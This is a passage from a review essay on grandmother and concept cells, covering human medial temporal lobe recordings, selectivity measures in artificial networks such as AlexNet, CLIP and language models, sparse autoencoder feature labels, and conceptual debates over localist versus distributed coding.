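The regions also changed between tasks. In one experiment, 1,162 neurons were active while patients first studied pictures and then tried to recognise them among new ones. The analysis found regions for 116 neurons during study and 140 during recognition, but only 30 neurons were in both groups, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Of those 30, only 16 had regions that overlapped by more than half. Some of this instability must come from false positives, which would rarely recur. Regions from the study phase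 still predicted somewhat higher firing to new pictures in the recognition phase, so they contain some real information.

### A search guided by meaning

Karkowski, Kehl and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, used the adaptive search from monkey experiments in patients, but searched by meaning instead of appearance. Their software analyses spikes as they arrive and, when a neuron responds to a picture, selects new pictures of things with similar meanings. This provides the closely related stimuli that a set of four or five identities lacks.

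The team found that concept cells have graded responses, which decline as a picture's meaning moves away from the preferred one. The decline was steepest in the hippocampus. Models that place each concept at a point in a continuous space described the population's activity better than models based on categories or on networks of links between concepts. This agrees with *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, which had found that patterns of activity across these cells reflect abstract meaning.

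However, averaging all-or-none responses can also produce a smooth curve. If ten neurons each respond all-or-none but have boundaries at different distances, their average response declines gradually. Averaging over showings has the same effect on a single neuron. One that fires a full burst on four showings out of ten appears to give a 40% response. To exclude this, one would need to check whether spike counts on individual showings take intermediate values or cluster at the top and bottom.

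The association data from De Falco and colleagues suggest that many of a neuron's other effective stimuli may be only weakly related to the first one found. A search by similarity could therefore also miss them, even if it described very well how the neuron's response declines as pictures become less like the first.

### Why the studies disagree

Brain region can't explain the conflict between the Rey and Cao studies, because both recorded from the amygdala and hippocampus, but it helps to explain why monkeys and people seem to differ. Chang and Tsao's monkey face cells follow an axis, but in both of the Cao studies, no more neurons did so than expected by chance. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (2026) reports that neurons in the human ventral temporal cortex, an earlier visual area, follow axes, while neurons in the medial temporal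 lobe respond to regions of the space those axes define. On this account, a neuron in the medial temporal lobe combines signals about several axes and responds when a stimulus falls in the right range on all of them.

The choice of stimuli explains more. A steeply tuned neuron will look all-or-none when tested with a few dissimilar celebrities, but testing it with hundreds of similar faces will reveal any slope in its response. The steep tuning that Karkowski and colleagues found in the hippocampus fits both observations.

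The selection of neurons probably matters as much. Rey's group chose pictures that had already produced strong responses in screening, so its sample favours cells with large, reliable bursts. Cao's group tested every neuron except those that fired too rarely, and accepted much weaker responses. The two groups may largely have described different neurons. I think the evidence for a mixture is fairly good, because the face study itself found some neurons that responded to celebrities who looked alike, some that responded to celebrities with related careers or lives, and others for which both or neither was true.

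For the mixture as a whole, knowing the first stimulus a neuron responds to only slightly improves a guess about the next one. None of these models could justify claiming that a neuron will not respond to anything outside its region.

### Eighty-three minutes of film

Films test a neuron with people who move, talk, turn away and appear with others. The presence of another person can affect the response, as when the Aniston neuron failed to respond to Aniston beside Brad Pitt. In *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity*, 29 patients watched all of *500 Days of Summer* while researchers recorded from 2,286 neurons in the medial temporal lobe and a nearby area. The researchers labelled every frame to show which of three main characters were present, whether the setting was indoors or outdoors, and whether there was a cut.

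Few neurons responded reliably when a character appeared. For Summer, the female lead, 46 did, or 2% of the total. By contrast, 193 of the 373 neurons in the parahippocampal cortex responded to camera cuts. When the researchers tried to detect Summer's presence from the firing of one neuron at a time, most neurons gave results little better than chance.

An artificial network that received the activity of all the neurons did better. It scored between 0.23 and 0.32 for the individual characters and 0.36 for the presence of any person, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The neurons that responded to cuts were the most useful for detecting cuts, but there was no such pattern for characters. Information about who was on screen therefore seems to be spread over many neurons that an experimenter would normally classify as unresponsive.

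The study also shows how easily such an analysis can produce inflated scores, because neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical. The network scored 0.99 for Summer when the researchers divided frames at random between training and testing, but 0.31 when they kept at least 32 seconds between the two sets.

The shortage of selective neurons is very weak evidence against concept cells. Statistical estimates suggest that each familiar thing activates between 0.26% and 0.54% of neurons, so between six and twelve of the 2,286 should respond to any given character. Most experiments on concept cells also begin by searching for pictures that the recorded neurons respond to, which isn't possible with a film's fixed cast.

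The successful decoding is more informative, though it doesn't show that the brain identifies Summer in this way. She appears in particular places, with particular people, and often while someone is talking. A neuron that responds to offices or to conversation could help the network detect her without representing her. The network also combined neurons from 29 brains, so no single brain had all the activity it used.

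### The same person in different stories

Every test so far varies what the patient sees. If a neuron's response also depends on the situation, showing the patient every person and object would still test only a fraction of the possibilities. Hippocampal neurons in rodents often respond differently when the surroundings or the task change.

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, looked for this in 737 units from the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients. In each session they selected two people or places, at least one of which had activated a neuron, and wrote two short stories about each. In one story, the narrator meets Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. In another, Chan appears at a different time and place. Patients heard the four stories and then retold them from memory, 10 to 15 times.

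Thirty-three units responded more to one of the two people or places. Only one of them responded differently to the two stories about its preferred item. The researchers could follow 22 of the 33 while patients retold the stories, and none of those 22 responded differently depending on the story. A decoder using all the units in a session could identify the person or place 84% of the time, but it identified the story no better than chance.

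One of the 33 neurons was an exception, so the true share of such neurons that change between two stories could still be as high as 14% (the 95% limit). The test may also have been stricter than intended. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it should have flagged an effect of story by chance in about seven of the 704 units that responded to neither item, but it flagged none. In further tests, responses to the two stories were statistically equivalent in at least 95% of cases, which makes large effects unlikely. Both stories used the same photograph of the person, but this can't explain the results from retelling, when no photograph of the person was on the screen.

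### When the question changes

In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. Sixteen patients saw a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Last seen in real life?", then two pictures to compare. Each session used five questions and four pictures, and each picture appeared about 30 times with each question.

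Of 3,109 neurons, 597 responded differently to different pictures and 200 to different questions, where chance would produce about three. The two groups overlapped little. One neuron fired to a biscuit whatever the question, while another fired to every picture but only after the question "Older?". Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations, such as one that fired to a train only when the patient had to judge which image was brighter. *Concept and location neurons in the human brain* (Mackay, Reber and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar division between cells for items and parahippocampal cells for locations.

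This broadly agrees with the story experiment, although the separation is less complete than it appears from the headline numbers. About 12% of the neurons that distinguished between pictures were also sensitive to the question. In the hippocampus, 21% were, and 10% of the picture neurons there responded to specific combinations of picture and question. The difference from the 3% in the story experiment could easily be due to chance, the larger number of showings or the kind of context, since a question changes what the patient has to do with a picture and a story changes only its background.

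Screening can miss the rare combination neurons because patients typically answer one question throughout a session, such as whether the picture contains a person. A neuron that responds to trains only when the patient is judging brightness would appear unresponsive in such a session. Repeating a half-hour session with each of five questions would take two and a half hours and still cover only five tasks.

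A task can also change which pictures a neuron responds to. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021) describes 61 concept neurons recorded while patients compared pictures. When patients had to compare a picture with a neuron's preferred concept, 33 of the neurons fired to pictures that normally had no effect on them. These responses began later than the usual ones. For example, an Aniston neuron might fire to a picture of a bridge if the patient had to decide whether the bridge was older than Aniston. An experimenter who recorded only the picture and the spike count would list the bridge as a second effective stimulus, although the neuron was probably responding to the thought of Aniston.

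### A cell for a person or for an event

A neuron that fires to Aniston might represent Aniston, or it might represent an evening the patient spent watching *Friends* with a sister. In the second case, no map of faces or concepts would predict the neuron's response to the sister, who isn't similar to Aniston in appearance or meaning.

Some well-known double responses fit this idea. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that the neuron that fired to Aniston and Lisa Kudrow did not respond to other members of the cast, so it was not simply a cell for *Friends*. Another neuron fired to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. A third fired to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, an actor in the comedy *Airplane!*. Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute these responses to links between concepts formed through a patient's experience,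 but concede that the aeroplane neuron might reflect a memory of watching the film.

*Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, by Luca Kolibius and colleagues, provides direct evidence for event cells. In their first experiment, patients saw an animal with two other pictures, of faces or places, and imagined a story that connected them. Later they saw the animal again and tried to recall the other two pictures. Each story occurred only once. The researchers looked for neurons that fired unusually strongly both when a patient formed a particular story and when the patient recalled it. They found 136 such neurons among 585 in the hippocampus, significantly more than in shuffled data, and 117 of them responded this way to just one story.

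A concept cell for the animal would also fire on both occasions. The researchers therefore excluded neurons that responded in the first second after the animal appeared. In a second experiment, they showed all the pictures again, six times each, and excluded any story in which a neuron responded to one of its pictures. This left 38 event neurons out of 216. There were still 36 even under a criterion so loose that 155 of the 216 neurons counted as concept cells.

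These controls cover only what was on the screen. A patient who imagines a story about a horse and the Eiffel Tower may add her own brother as the rider. A concept cell for the brother would fire when she invented the story and again when she recalled it. It would pass every control because nobody showed her a picture of him. Arruda and Quian Quiroga similarly object that patients may have reactivated the same concept both times. They add that a single comparison between learning and recall is a weak basis for classifying a neuron.

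Researchers can separate the two interpretations by using two memories that share a person. A cell for the person should fire in both, and a cell for an event in only one. Rey and colleagues did this in their story experiment, and the results favour the interpretation that the cells represent the person. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* also favours this interpretation. It found that after patients learned a story, neurons for its concepts became active together again in slow-wave sleep, but not in the order of the story's events.

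The story experiment is less decisive about event cells than about concept cells, because the researchers could screen only for concept cells. They chose people already known to drive a neuron, but they could not search in advance for neurons that would join a memory the patient had not yet formed. With 737 units and four stories in each session, the experiment had 2,948 chances to find a neuron that favoured a single story. On average, 0.26% of neurons in the hippocampus respond to a familiar thing. If the same share joined each new memory, about eight neurons should have favoured a single story. The experiment found at most one while patients were learning the stories, which is strong evidence against event cells that common. If the share were 0.06%, the estimate for the most selective cells, fewer than two would be expected, and finding one or none would be unsurprising.

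Kolibius, Josselyn and Hanslmayr (2025) propose in *On the origin of memory neurons in the human hippocampus* that event cells develop into concept cells as memories overlap. A neuron might first join the memory of meeting someone at a party, then take part in later memories of the same person, until that person is the only thing those memories have in common. Rey's group used familiar people, for whom this process would already be complete. A sharper test would be to introduce the patient to a stranger on two occasions and record from the same neurons throughout. After the first meeting, an event cell should respond to the room as well as to the stranger. If the proposal is right, further meetings in other places should weaken its response to the room but not to the person.

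## Artificial neural networks, where far more stimuli can be tested

In a session with a patient, researchers can record a few dozen neurons and show about a hundred pictures, but they cannot remove one neuron to see what the patient then forgets. Researchers on both sides of the grandmother-cell debate therefore also study artificial neural networks, which are programs built from simple units that add up weighted inputs and pass on the result. They can read the exact activity of every unit, so they don't have to sort spikes or worry about missing silent cells. They can also show a network millions of inputs, or switch off a unit and see what the network gets wrong.

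This shrinks the problem of the untested stimulus but doesn't remove it. AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, learned from about 1.3 million photographs in a collection called ImageNet. If a unit ignored all of them, and they were a random sample, the 3/*n* limit would be about 0.0002%. But they are pictures that people chose to take and share, not a random sample of possible images. The number of different images that AlexNet can accept has more than 360,000 digits, so even 0.0002% of them is an enormous number. (Nearly all of them look like static.)

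### A world of a thousand words

Some networks have so few possible inputs that all of them can be tested. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues trained a network to hold words in short-term memory. According to the University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014), a network that stored one word at a time learned a distributed code, while one that had to store several at once learned units that each responded to a single word. The number of these localist units increased with the number of words the network had to store at once.

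Bowers and his co-authors attribute this to the "superposition catastrophe", the same ambiguity that produces Földiák's "ghosts". When a memory combines overlapping patterns, the blend can also match words that the memory doesn't contain. Units that each represent a single word avoid this ambiguity.

In a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) tested networks on every possible word. They built each word from one of ten opening sounds, one of ten vowels and one of ten endings, which gave 1,000 words in total. Some networks learned to repeat lists of up to nine words, and others learned words one at a time, from a vocabulary of either 30 or 300. The team then recorded how all 200 units in each network's middle layer responded to all 1,000 words, including those not used in its training.

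Only the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary developed selective units. One of them was active for every word containing the letter K and inactive for every other word, so its selectivity for single words is known exactly. Of the 200 units, 29 were more active for every word with a certain letter than for any word without it, by a clear margin. The network trained on lists from the small vocabulary succeeded on familiar words with a distributed code, apparently by guessing the most likely ones, but failed badly on new words. So the need to hold several things at once favoured localist units only when guessing did not work.

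These units represent letters rather than words, which a small test could easily have missed. K occurs in a tenth of the words, so an experimenter who tried ten random words would have a 39% chance of seeing the K unit respond to exactly one, and might well name the unit after that word. The test covered every word shown singly, but the network had to remember lists, and there are about 10²⁷ possible lists of nine words.

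Bowers and colleagues also switched off the selective units one by one. On average, the network then failed on about a quarter of the words containing the letter the unit was selective for, and on almost none of the others. But a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. Two units were selective for the vowel *i*. Removing the one with nearly perfect selectivity caused no errors, while removing the less selective one made the network fail on every word with that vowel. The less selective unit may have been a backup for the other, but this can't explain why the network also still worked without its only unit for *x*.

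### How an unselective unit gets a high score

Networks that classify photographs handle one image at a time, so on this account they have less need for localist units. Researchers had still reported many "object detectors" in them. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) suspected that these reports resulted from the measures of selectivity used. The team, which included Bowers, recorded the responses of more than 5,000 units in AlexNet to all 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly.

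One common measure, precision, uses the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly. It is the share of them that belong to the commonest category. Earlier work had called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 75%. Another measure, class-conditional mean activity selectivity, compares a unit's average activity for its best category, μ_A, with its average for all other images, μ_other:

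selectivity = (μ_A − μ_other) ÷ (μ_A + μ_other)

A score of 1 means the unit is active only for its best category, and 0 means the two averages are equal. The table describes a made-up unit tested with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each.

| Images | Number | Unit's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterflies, wings spread | 60 | 20 |
| All other monarch butterflies | 940 | 8 |
| Images in 50 other categories | 50,000 | 9 |
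| Images in the remaining 949 categories | 949,000 | 0 |

The 60 images that activate the unit most strongly are all monarch butterflies, so its precision is 100%. Its average activity is 8.72 for monarchs and 0.45 for everything else, because 949 of the other 999 categories don't activate it. The other score, which compares these averages, is therefore 0.90. Yet the unit responds more strongly to 50,000 images of other things than to most monarchs. Adding more categories that don't activate the unit would raise this score further.

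A real unit in AlexNet came close to this. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. Its mean-activity score was 0.92, so by the usual standard it was a monarch butterfly detector. But those 59 were a small fraction of the 1,241 monarchs, 72 of which didn't activate it at all. Gale and colleagues also found the activation threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, and over 99% of the images above it showed something else.

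That last figure sounds worse than it is, because there were about 580 other images for every monarch. If 92% of monarchs and only 10% of other images passed the threshold, other images would still make up 98% of those that passed. A fairer standard is that a grandmother cell should respond more to every monarch than to any other image. In the best unit in the sample, 8% of the monarchs drew a stronger response than every other image. No unit came near the 100% that some of the word-memory units reached for their letters.

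This is good evidence against grandmother units for AlexNet's 1,000 categories, but weaker evidence that the units aren't selective for anything, since a unit could be perfectly selective for a wing pattern that nobody had labelled. Gale and colleagues suggest that the monarch unit responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs.

Synthesised images, which researchers also use to study monkey neurons, did little to help name such features. The team generated 100 images that strongly activated each unit and asked volunteers whether the images had an object in common. In the two hidden layers tested this way, at least 80% of volunteers saw a common object for fewer than 5% of units. Even that agreement could be misleading. Volunteers agreed that one unit's images showed dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but its average activity was highest for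 monitors.

### Units for people

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text from the internet, has units in its image-processing part that more closely resemble the concept cells found in patients. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes one that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". It also describes units for Donald Trump, Jesus and Hitler. The paper reports no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but a unit for *Friends* responded to her. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of units rather than a dedicated unit for each.

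Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that activated the Trump unit to different degrees. Of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump. The unit also responded, less strongly, to associates such as Mike Pence, and its activity fell below zero for rainbow flags and Martin Luther King Jr. Whether it counts as a unit for one man or for a political circle therefore depends on the threshold, as it does for some neurons in patients. Because of these associations, Goh and colleagues avoid calling such units grandmother neurons and instead compare them to topics, with the named person as the highest peak in a landscape of related people and things.

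Other inputs were much harder to anticipate. One unit responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. A unit that responded to angels also responded to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. Shared spelling probably explains these combinations, although Goh and colleagues could not rule out coincidence. An experimenter who had found the response to Philadelphia and then tested other American cities would never have found the response to the Philippines.

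*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* classed 38 of 50 units sampled from one layer as interpretable and nine as responding to several unrelated things. These figures may overstate how interpretable the units are, because they are based on synthesised images and on the photographs and words that activated each unit most. A unit like the made-up monarch detector, for example, would have counted as interpretable.

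Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, later looked for similar units, or "entity cells", in seven language models that process only text. They used 200 well-known people, places and other entities. For each one, they gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and picked the unit whose activity at the name was strongest and most consistent.

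The clearest results came from the model Qwen2.5-7B. When the team multiplied the activity of its Obama unit by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump hardly changed. Such interventions had a selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities. The team could also supply an identity by replacing the name in a question with "X" and setting the matching unit to its usual activity. The model's five most likely continuations then included the start of a correct answer for 63% of 109 questions it could normally answer, compared with 2% when the team activated a unit for something else. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same unit, and the team found similar stability for acronyms and names in other languages.

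This is the strongest evidence from a large network that a single unit can be enough to indicate one individual. It is much weaker evidence that the unit represents nothing else. Units were selected by their average activity squared, divided by the spread, across phrases about one entity. A unit that responded equally to every American president would therefore score just as well for Obama as one that responded only to him. The interventions show that recall of the control entities doesn't depend on the unit, but the unit could still respond to them. Multiplying the unit's activity by −3 is also more drastic than removing it, since this reverses the activity's sign and triples its size. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models.

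### Three labels for one unit

A large test set can still mislead if it comes from a single source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave BERT, an earlier language model from Google, 164,246 questions from the website Quora. The sentences that most activated unit 221 of the final layer asked about the meaning of songs, with the titles in quotation marks, so the unit seemed to respond to song titles. In sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to events introduced by a date, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In novels, it responded most strongly to people taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

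The Quora questions were not a random sample of English. If they had been, a second sample of English should have produced similar top sentences. Using only the model's activity, the team could tell with high accuracy which of four collections a sentence came from. Testing more Quora questions would have made the song-title label look more secure without adding any sentences about battles.

Across 25 randomly chosen units, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit in the four collections. They also tested random directions, each of which combines many units into one score. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions and 80% of those for single units, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. So a clear theme among the top sentences doesn't show that a unit is special. BERT places similar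 sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in a given direction are likely to have something in common.

The top ten sentences are also a poor guide to how strongly a unit responds in absolute terms. For most pairs of collections, every top-ten sentence from one activated the unit more than any top-ten sentence from the other. An experimenter who saw only the collection with the weaker responses would have named the unit after sentences that activated it less. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to test any interpretation on several collections. They also found some words whose frequency changed steadily with a unit's activity in all four collections.

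### Features that fire outside their labels

Many researchers have since stopped expecting single units to have single meanings. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) gives a version of the classic objection that there are too few neurons: if a network has more independent concepts than units, some concepts have to share units. Researchers also call this superposition, and they hope to recover the separate concepts from the mixture.

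The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activity of one layer from a much larger set of "features", using only a few of them for any input. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activity, and ideally to a single concept. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that there are typically between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to read through. A language model therefore writes a label for each feature from text that activates it, and a language model also scores the label. Nobody has a list of correct labels to check these against.

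Labels made this way can be too narrow, and the error will go undetected if the test contains none of the feature's other triggers. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text collection. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain neither about 90% of the time. If the strongest examples all mention Socrates, the label will mention only Socrates. If the two triggers are equally common, it would take about 60,000 random tokens to have a 95% chance of including a mention of Los Angeles.

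Zhang and Wang also object to averaging label scores equally over all features, because some features contribute much more than others. In the autoencoders they tested, the ten features that fired most often typically supplied about 8% of the activity for any input. The features that contributed most were systematically harder to interpret. An autoencoder can therefore have a good average score even if its most important features have poor labels.

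Weak responses are another source of activity that a label may not describe. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, scored how well feature descriptions fitted the text that activated each feature. The fit was good for strong activity but worsened as activity weakened, even though these features had been chosen for their straightforward meanings. The study also gives a reason not to worry much about this, because setting weak activity to zero made features more specific without making the reconstructed activity much less accurate. This is a better defence of a high threshold than neuroscientists can usually offer, because it tests what the weak responses contribute.

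Mismatches can be worse when going from the label back to the network. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) took written rules for sets of tokens that activated two units together, then used each rule to search the autoencoder. Only 19% of the tokens found this way fitted the rule. For example, a rule for farming terms led to a unit for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

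Researchers can also try to write counterexamples themselves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used a language model to analyse text that activated a supposed reasoning feature, propose what else the feature might be responding to, and write text with that pattern but no reasoning. A text counted against the label if the feature's activity exceeded half its maximum on the original examples. The method resembles a search for a neuron's best stimulus, but it looks for the stimulus most likely to refute the label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested five features with coffee-related labels on words chosen to fit each label. One of them, labelled as references to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", responded very little to any of the words.

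### Features that stay silent inside their labels

The drinks feature failed in the opposite way from the Socrates one, by not firing on text that fit its label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose published label, third-person singular verbs, was true of the examples but far too broad. Sentences written to fit the label didn't activate the feature, because it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

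The cause may be something other than a wrong label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used no labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that had scored well for interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer.

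With only ten passages per feature, luck could explain many of the 82. If every feature responded to 80% of suitable text, about 44 would still score half or less. Luck can't explain the 23, since fewer than one would be expected. Poor imitations are also an unlikely explanation. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

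These numbers may underestimate how common the problem is, because Tian and colleagues left out nearly four-fifths of the features they sampled, including the rarest. Autoencoders with more features also had lower average sensitivity. One known cause is that a general feature can fail to fire when a more specific one fires instead, so that a feature for mathematics does not fire on algebra. Its top examples would all concern mathematics and would not reveal the gap.

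Measuring both kinds of error exactly requires knowing the true features in advance. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) therefore uses artificial data built from 16,384 known features represented in 768 dimensions. It matches each feature an autoencoder extracts to the closest true one, then calculates how often the true feature is present when the extracted one fires, and how often the extracted one fires when the true feature is present.

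## Conceptual arguments: would complete testing settle the question?

Suppose an experimenter could test a neuron as completely as researchers can test a feature in artificial data. A patient can recognise 10,000 things, and the experimenter has shown the patient each one often enough to average out chance variation. The neuron fires 20 extra spikes per second in response to Jennifer Aniston, 8 to Lisa Kudrow, 4 to each of six actresses who look a little like Aniston, and none to the other 9,992 things.

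Even if every stimulus had been tested, researchers would still disagree about whether a neuron is a grandmother cell. *Neural Representation And The Cortical Code* (2000) begins with a more general version of this problem, which is how someone would decode the activity of every neuron in the brain if they could measure it.

Even a complete list of pictures would not fully describe a neuron's selectivity, because its response to a picture can depend on what the person sees in it. Barwich describes an experiment in which patients saw an ambiguous picture, such as a blend of Bill Clinton's face and George Bush's. The neurons' responses matched whom the patient reported seeing, not how closely the picture resembled either man. A full record would therefore need two entries for the same image, one for each way of seeing it.

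### Responding to a thing and coding for it

Most of the conceptual arguments come from an exchange in *Psychological Review*. Bowers defended grandmother cells there in 2009, two pairs of critics commented in 2010, and he replied the same year. His central claim was that a neuron can respond to several things while coding for only one.

He illustrated this with the interactive activation model, which McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981 to explain how people read words. As Plaut and McClelland describe it, the model has three layers. Units in the first detect strokes, those in the second detect letters at each of four positions, and those in the third each stand for one word. When "blur" appears, its four letters activate the unit for "blur". The unit for "blue" also becomes partly active, because "blue" has three of the same letters in the same positions. "Glue" and "clue" would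 also partly activate the unit for "blue".

Testing the "blue" unit on every English word would show that several words activate it, although its designers built it to represent one. On Bowers's account, a cell's activity counts as recognition only when it passes a threshold. With a threshold of 15 spikes per second, the imaginary neuron recognises only Aniston.

Plaut and McClelland accept that localist units behave this way, but they think this makes the theory harder to test. Most localist theories also assume several copies of each unit. Localist and distributed codes then both predict that each item activates many units and that each unit responds at least a little to many items.

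They also object that Bowers never defined "codes for". Their best guess is that he means where the brain stores its knowledge of a thing. If someone deletes the "time" unit from the reading model, the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word, because only that unit's connections stored the knowledge that those four letters make a word. A network with distributed knowledge stores this information across connections that serve many words. Either kind of stored knowledge can produce distributed activity. If Bowers means this, a complete record of responses is the wrong kind of evidence, because it doesn't show which connections store the knowledge.

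The same units can also be localist for one set of items and distributed for another. Each letter unit in the model stands for one letter in one position, so the layer is localist for letters. But the word "time" activates four letter units, each of which also helps represent other words, so the layer is distributed for words. A researcher therefore has to specify the items before asking whether a neuron is localist.

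### Is responding most strongly enough?

In *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, Page (2017) offers a definition that allows partial responses. A model is localist for faces if every familiar face has at least one unit that responds most strongly to it, and that maximal response serves to signal that the face is present. The imaginary neuron could qualify as an Aniston cell under this definition.

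The first half of the definition is easy to satisfy. Suppose a million neurons respond to 10,000 things at random, graded rates, so that no neuron is dedicated to one thing. Each neuron still responds most to one thing, and each thing is the strongest stimulus for about 100 neurons. The second half therefore has to distinguish a localist code from a distributed one. It concerns how other neurons use the response, which a record of responses can't show.

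Page uses the definition to challenge an influential argument for distributed coding. In 1996, Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed recordings from 14 face cells in monkeys and estimated how many faces *N* such neurons could represent with 50% accuracy:

number of faces ≈ 3 × 2^(0.4*N*)

This gives about 5 faces for two neurons and 110 for thirteen. The number of faces that grandmother cells can represent should grow only in proportion to the number of cells, so Abbott and his co-authors concluded that the code was "truly distributed".

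Page replies that this holds only for grandmother cells that are silent for everyone else. His grandmother resembled his great-aunt, and neither looked like the wrestler Giant Haystacks. A cell for his great-aunt would therefore respond more to his grandmother than to the wrestler, and an observer could use the difference to tell which was present. Each additional cell adds information of this kind. When Page simulated a localist network using descriptions of 110 faces, it reproduced the pattern in the monkey data.

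The reply also weakens the argument against grandmother cells from Rolls and Tovee's finding that broadly tuned neurons carry more information about faces than perfect grandmother cells would. Graded grandmother cells would also carry more information than perfect ones. The data are therefore compatible with a localist code, but that is not evidence that the monkeys have one.

### Which experiences count as one thing?

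To say that a neuron codes for one thing, a researcher also has to know what counts as one thing. Plaut and McClelland start with an easy case, McClelland's maternal grandmother, who is a specific person. They then consider Plaut's 2001 Volkswagen Jetta, a tulip in a vase on McClelland's dining table, and the piece of toast they imagine Bowers ate on the morning of 28 February 2009.

Bowers encountered that toast only once, so he can't have recognised it with a cell that had learned to respond to it. He must have relied on his experience of other toast. The same is true of most passing cars and of dogs in the park. A theory of recognition that covered only individual things would therefore miss much of what people recognise.

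A localist can assign cells to classes instead. The "time" unit already works this way, since it responds to every printed instance of the word. But it is hard to decide how finely to divide the classes. Slices of toast, for example, differ in bread, brownness and topping. A single cell for all toast would not distinguish Marmite from jam, which matters to anyone who hates Marmite. Separate cells for the two would still ignore other differences that sometimes matter.

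The remaining option is a cell for every piece of toast a person has eaten. A new piece would activate many of these cells, and their combined activity would identify it as toast. Plaut and McClelland argue that this is no longer a localist code, because the knowledge used to recognise the new piece is spread over many cells.

Bowers answered in 2010 that the theory requires single neurons only for "an equivalent class of familiar things". McClelland needs a cell for a particular tulip only if he can tell it apart from other tulips. If he can't, one cell for tulips in general is enough, and the distinctive look of each tulip could come from activity at lower levels of the visual system.

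This is a good answer to the claim that there are too few neurons, but it also reduces what grandmother cells explain. Suppose McClelland notices a tulip with a torn petal for the first time and removes it. The tulip cell can't guide his choice, because it responds to all the tulips in the vase. Cells at lower levels have to pick out the damaged one, probably with a distributed code. Page accepts this kind of division of labour, since he thinks a localist model can also contain distributed representations.

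Bowers's answer treats a person as a category whose members are different views or encounters. Coltheart (2017), in *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, rejects this usage. He reserves "grandmother cell" for a cell that responds to one physical object, such as a particular woman or car. He calls a cell that responds to all elderly ladies or all cars a gnostic unit, though both kinds of cell are localist.

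Complete testing would not settle this disagreement. If Charles Gross's hand cell responded to every hand and to nothing else, it would be a grandmother cell for Bowers but not for Coltheart. Bowers replied to Coltheart that neurons may sort things at different levels, with the hand cell at a general level and the Aniston neuron at a more specific one. Thomas and French add that people learn to recognise their own grandmother much as they learn what grandmothers are, through many encounters in different settings. The choice of definition makes little difference to the biology, but it affects which evidence counts. Coltheart's definition excludes the hand cell without any test, while Bowers's requires testing whether it responds to all hands.

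### Could anything refute the hypothesis?

Allowing a cell to represent any familiar class risks letting a defender widen the class after every new response. Barwich criticises recent attempts to revive the idea of grandmother cells for adjusting the definition to fit new observations.

Her criticism doesn't apply to every qualification. The restriction to familiar things was not a response to experiments with unfamiliar faces, because Bowers had stated it in 2009, and he finds it in work as far back as Konorski's. The class that a cell is said to represent is much easier to adjust after an experiment.

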